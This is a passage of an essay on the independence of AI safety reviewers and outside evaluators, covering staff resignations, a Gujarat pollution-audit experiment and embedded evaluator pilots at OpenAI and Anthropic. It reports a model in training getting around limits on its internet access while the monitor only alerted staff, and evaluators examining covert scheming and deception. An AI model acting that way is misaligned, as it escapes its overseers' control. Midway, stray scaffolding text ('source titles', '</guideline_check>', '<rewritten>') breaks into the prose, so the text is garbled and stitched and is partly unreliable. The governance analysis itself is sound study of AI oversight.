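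David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is the most directly relevant to system cards. He had worked there for more than three years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying this moment needs a humility that doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence.

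Robinson's example was OpenAI's second major containment failure. The company had improved its security after the attack on Hugging Face, but a model in training later got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. He thinks a company that learns by trial and error will keep having such failures, and that they will grow more serious as models improve. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power.

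OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done so in some recent decisions, but that doesn't fully answer Robinson's criticism. Optimistic managers will pause once they see a problem, but he was worried about problems they don't expect. He described something close to shared mission belief, and if he is right, it affected people who sincerely thought they were being careful.

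### Whom the public hears

People who resign in public are usually dissatisfied, and they may want to justify an expensive decision to themselves. Contented employees have less reason to write publicly about their employer, and unhappy employees who stay have much more to lose by doing so. These effects do not offset each other predictably.

An outsider can infer little about how many safety staff are worried from how many speak publicly. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff. At the first, 20 think the company is reckless, and 10 of them resign and criticise it. Of the other 80, 10 praise it publicly. At the second, 60 think the company is reckless, but only 10 of them resign and criticise it, and 10 of the other 40 praise it publicly. In both cases the public hears ten critics and ten supporters, although the second company has three times as many worried staff.

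The most useful account would come from someone who objected to a release, changed the decision and stayed at the company. Such accounts rarely become public, partly because giving one would mean describing confidential discussions. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in their October note that "spirited and highly critical" debates happen every day and are essential to making the right decisions. But they manage the people whose freedom to object is in doubt. The Anthropic employee who discounted the influence of shares described arguing internally for costly measures but did not say how often those arguments succeeded.

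Some decisions suggest that objections can work. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model frequently ignored instructions. Safety staff may have persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may have already seen that an unreliable product would sell badly. An outsider could tell which happened only if the company published what each group recommended before the decision.

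Staff who remain sometimes speak out together. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed July's petition for a slower pace, and she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone employed at the leading developers. If her guess is right, at least that share of staff were willing to sign a demand that their employers might dislike. More may have agreed with it but been afraid to sign, or would have agreed but never saw it.

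Departures also change the group that makes the next decision. In November 2023, about 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. Transformer found that four prominent safety and policy staff, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and Cullen O'Keefe, appeared not to have signed. By mid-May 2024, all four had left, and the reviewers who remained had fewer colleagues likely to tell them they were wrong. The four left for different reasons, and Leike had himself called on the board to resign, so the letter doesn't clearly separate loyal staff from critics.

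## What formal safeguards and outside evaluators can change

The best evidence that changing how assessors get work and are paid can make their reports more honest comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists changed the rules for some auditors, kept them the same for others and compared the results. Employees' accounts of their companies don't provide such a comparison, so they can't show whether different rules would have led to different advice.

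### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what the factory releases into the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The rules already included familiar safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

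These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers studied 473 factories in two industrial regions and changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and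 the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of the time that a factory met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones. The new rules cut this rate of false reports by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. Factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

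Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared the work each of these firms did under the new rules with its work under the old ones, and the improvement remained. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the same factories got all of them. The changes probably depend on one another. Checks are a weak deterrent if lenient auditors still get rehired, and an auditor can take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checks. Even if only a fifth of the readings are checked, an auditor who invented ten would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked, assuming each reading is selected independently.

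The researchers present their experiment partly as a test of Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's claim that auditors can't stay impartial when they are closely tied to their clients. The experiment is a better test of self-interest than of belief. An auditor who reports a reading he never took knows he is lying, and he stops when he no longer gains from it. Nobody in the experiment had reason to think that a textile factory's success would make the world safer. Some of the improvement could still have come from a reduction in sincere bias. Working for a side was enough to bias E-Settle's agents, and an auditor assigned by the regulator may stop thinking of himself as working for the factory.

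An AI company could copy the checks by having a second team rerun a random fifth of its safety tests. This would catch a tester who gave up too early or graded too generously. But rerunning tests cannot settle how much danger is acceptable or what a competitor would have done, and belief in the company's mission can influence those judgments most.

### Protecting internal staff

Caputo wants AI companies to give safety staff some of the protections that the leaders of independent government agencies have. When he wrote in 2024, OpenAI's board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from an advisory group that the chief executive had appointed.

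Caputo would require the board to ratify the appointment of safety reviewers, while OpenAI's framework at the time only called for consulting the board. Ratification would mainly help independence in appearance. It would help independence in fact if directors used their vote to reject agreeable candidates, but directors who share the company's mission may prefer reviewers who share it too.

He also proposes protection from removal like that of the Federal Reserve's leaders, whom the president can dismiss only for cause. This reduces the intimidation threat. For the reviewer with $4 million in shares, cutting the chance of dismissal from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the expected cost of objecting from about $140,000 to $60,000.

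Someone still has to decide what counts as cause for dismissal. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October disagree about that, so a rule that left the decision to managers would protect very little. A committee of the board could hear both sides before a dismissal took effect. Managers could still retaliate in smaller ways, such as changing an employee's assignments, which some members of Boeing's unit reported.

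Caputo's third proposal is to pay for safety work from money set aside in advance, so that its funding doesn't depend on the company's growth. NASA's safety staff lacked this protection before the Columbia accident. Separate funding reduces intimidation because managers can't cut the team's budget after an unwelcome finding. But it reduces self-interest only if the company also replaces the reviewer's shares with cash.

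Caputo accepts that these protections would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. He also doubts they would be enough, since even OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him.

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that leading AI developers need an internal audit function that reports to the board. These auditors could check, for instance, whether testers set the pass mark before seeing the results, or whether the risk report that reached the directors matched the one the safety team wrote. They would not decide whether a model was safe. Internal audit reduces the self-review threat because the auditors had no part in the work they check. It also gives the board a source of information besides the advisory group. But internal auditors are employees too, and Brundage and colleagues think internal audit is not independent enough to give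 outsiders credible assurance on its own.

A company could also protect dissent by guaranteeing that written objections reach the board. To reduce intimidation, a board committee could review any change to an objector's pay or duties for a year or two afterwards. Outsiders would still have little reason to trust the system until the company published how many objections it received and what it did about them.

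Since January 2026, California law has barred AI developers from retaliating against employees who manage catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

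| Safeguard | Main threat it reduces | Effect on independence in fact | Effect on independence in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board ratifies appointments | Intimidation | Small, unless directors want reviewers who disagree | Moderate |
| Dismissal only for cause | Intimidation | Large for a reviewer who has doubts | Moderate, if someone outside management judges the cause |
| Separate funds | Intimidation and self-interest | Large if cash also replaces shares | Large |
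| Internal audit | Self-review | Moderate, mainly by catching broken procedures | Small |
| Protected dissent | Intimidation | Moderate, because doubts reach the board | Small until the company publishes the results |

The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has tested these protections at an AI company. The protections would do little to change the mind of a reviewer who is sincerely too optimistic. To correct her judgment, the company needs someone who might see the evidence differently.

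### What outside evaluators had before

Outside evaluators have usually had to work quickly and on the developer's terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1. The standard bars payment that depends on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

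The AEF-1 standard also notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Because of AEF-1, it told readers how little time it had, though the standard did not get it more.

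Developers have also controlled what evaluators publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and METR (2026) disclosed this at the top. Readers could then allow for OpenAI's influence, but experiments on disclosure suggest they would have had trouble judging how much.

Embedded evaluators are meant to have better access because they work inside the company. OpenAI tried this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

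The two researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators were not allowed to reveal what OpenAI had removed. The trial probably improved OpenAI's safeguards, but it gave outsiders little evidence for judging them.

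### Anthropic and Accenture

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and was discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

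Accenture and Anthropic had already set up a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture helps persuade other companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's fee for the evaluation may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but the joint business is a bigger concern. A critical report from Faculty could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell, which creates a self-interest threat. Accenture already promotes the product whose developer it would assess, which creates an advocacy threat.

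In an open letter, evaluators objected to such arrangements and said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also asked for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about the conflict, and Accenture referred NPR to the companies' press releases, which did not mention it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust them. The companies could give people more reason to trust Faculty's evaluators by publishing its contract and explaining how they keep the evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude.

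### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

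Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operated. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could approve or block the first report by an evaluator it also pays. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but would remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

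AI companies have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who learned how one developer trains its models could help another developer, even by accident. But judging a danger may require the same facts. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain training method causes a model to hide its mistakes. Reporting only that "some training increased concealment" would keep the method secret but leave other experts unable to check the finding.

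### OpenAI's four evaluators

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the four groups in its November pilots would get access to some of the resources its own researchers use. It presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI executives signed with President Trump in September.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
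|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for success | It covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
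| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Among outside evaluators' stays with a published length, this is the longest. OpenAI may withhold material from the team for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

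The rules on interviews matter because employees often know about problems that don't appear in the records. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

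Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was switched off during a training run. To tell Apollo, she may first have to let OpenAI, her employer, know that she wants to talk. If she goes ahead, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs, but it can report her account only if it finds the gap or OpenAI confirms it. An employee who feared retaliation would probably keep quiet.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail. The pilot will last six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

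Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This is a useful safeguard because the committee can compare what the evaluators found with what OpenAI let the public read. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

text's source titles, if any, and there are none.
</guideline_check>

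<rewritten>
These terms are better than those of the summer trial, when evaluators couldn't disclose redactions, but they are much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what evaluators could investigate.

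OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. That is a reasonable defence of a first trial, and OpenAI didn't have to go even this far. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could find every test well designed without learning whether executives had overruled the people who ran them.

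In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the assessment so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Apollo's head of research reportedly said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single news report, and Apollo has yet to publish its findings. If the report is accurate, Apollo's right to explain the assessment's limits may be the most valuable part of the agreement.

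### Whether outsiders escape mission belief

Outside evaluators usually have no reason to think that a particular AI company must win, so they are less likely than its employees to accept a danger because a rival might be worse. But many believe strongly in outside evaluation itself, and that belief can also affect what they write.

METR and Redwood have been unusually open about the constraints they faced when investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But according to Reuters, they told readers that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with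 the worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

That worry resembles a safety researcher's hope that her company will succeed. Both give someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe a reason to soften criticism now to keep her influence. The evaluators' reasoning may have been right, since a harsher report that ended outside access could have left everyone less safe. But a reader who only wants to know how OpenAI behaved can't tell how much the evaluators' hopes for future access affected the report's tone.

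Refusing payment doesn't remove this dependence. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has acknowledged that free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares an office building with some AI company staff and that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. An auditor would recognise both a self-interest threat and a familiarity threat.

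Earlier work can create a self-review threat too. Apollo Research previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. It will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages similar behaviour. The threat is smaller because Apollo tested OpenAI's methods rather than designing them, but Apollo might still be slow to question conclusions it helped to reach.

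Outsiders who fear losing control of AI may also be too strict, but they don't always expect the worst. Redwood exists because of the fear that models will cheat on their tasks to serve long-term goals. Yet Alex Mallen, who works there, told NPR there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't do this, and he called that very good news.

A company choosing an assessor may therefore have to accept one threat to independence to avoid another. Staff at a large consulting firm probably have fewer friends among AI safety researchers, but the firm may want to sell the developer's products. A small non-profit can refuse the developer's money, but its staff may be friends with the developer's staff and share their worldview. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI models, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough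 expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to use auditors who have conflicts of interest without ignoring those conflicts. They propose that the lead auditor own no shares in the company and that other team members disclose theirs. Someone who recently left the developer could do a narrow technical job but not lead the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. Under that rule, Apollo would note that OpenAI had withheld training records and also treat OpenAI's claim about that training as less well supported.

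These proposals mostly reduce self-interest and secrecy. To limit the effect of evaluators' beliefs, a company or regulator could send the same evidence to two evaluators with different backgrounds and publish both conclusions. If a non-profit focused on catastrophic risk and an engineer from another industry both found a model acceptable, their agreement would be less likely to come from a shared worldview.

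### Who should choose the assessor

In all these trials, the developer chose the evaluators, which could bias the results even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose five honest evaluators would put the risk from the same model at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 per cent. Picking one at random would give an estimate of 5 per cent on average. A company that knew their views could pick the first and get 2 per cent without pressuring anyone. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove that advantage.

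OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked the most agreeable evaluators available, since METR had already published unwelcome findings about the company. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be polite. Brundage and colleagues therefore think banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the problem well but would also benefit from steadier funding.

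Lawmakers have mostly let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, asks them to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for a company that has searched and found nobody suitable. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which a state department can approve up to five organisations to certify AI developers. A certificate would help a developer in court. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations of this kind.

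Under such schemes, developers would typically still choose and pay their assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives assessors a financial reason to set low standards, even if the state licenses them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money.

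Insurance would give assessors a good reason to be accurate about accidents that an insurer can afford, but it works less well for catastrophes. If an insurer has $5 billion and a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The insurer would therefore have too little reason to worry about the disasters that safety staff most want to prevent.

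Under a scheme closer to Gujarat's, every large developer would pay into a common fund. A public body would assign qualified evaluators at random, pay them the same whatever they found, and have a second group repeat some of their tests. With so few evaluators available, the body would often have to accept people with ties to the industry, but the developer could no longer choose which ones. The body would also need legal power to obtain records, because a randomly assigned evaluator can't do much if the developer still decides what the evaluator may see.
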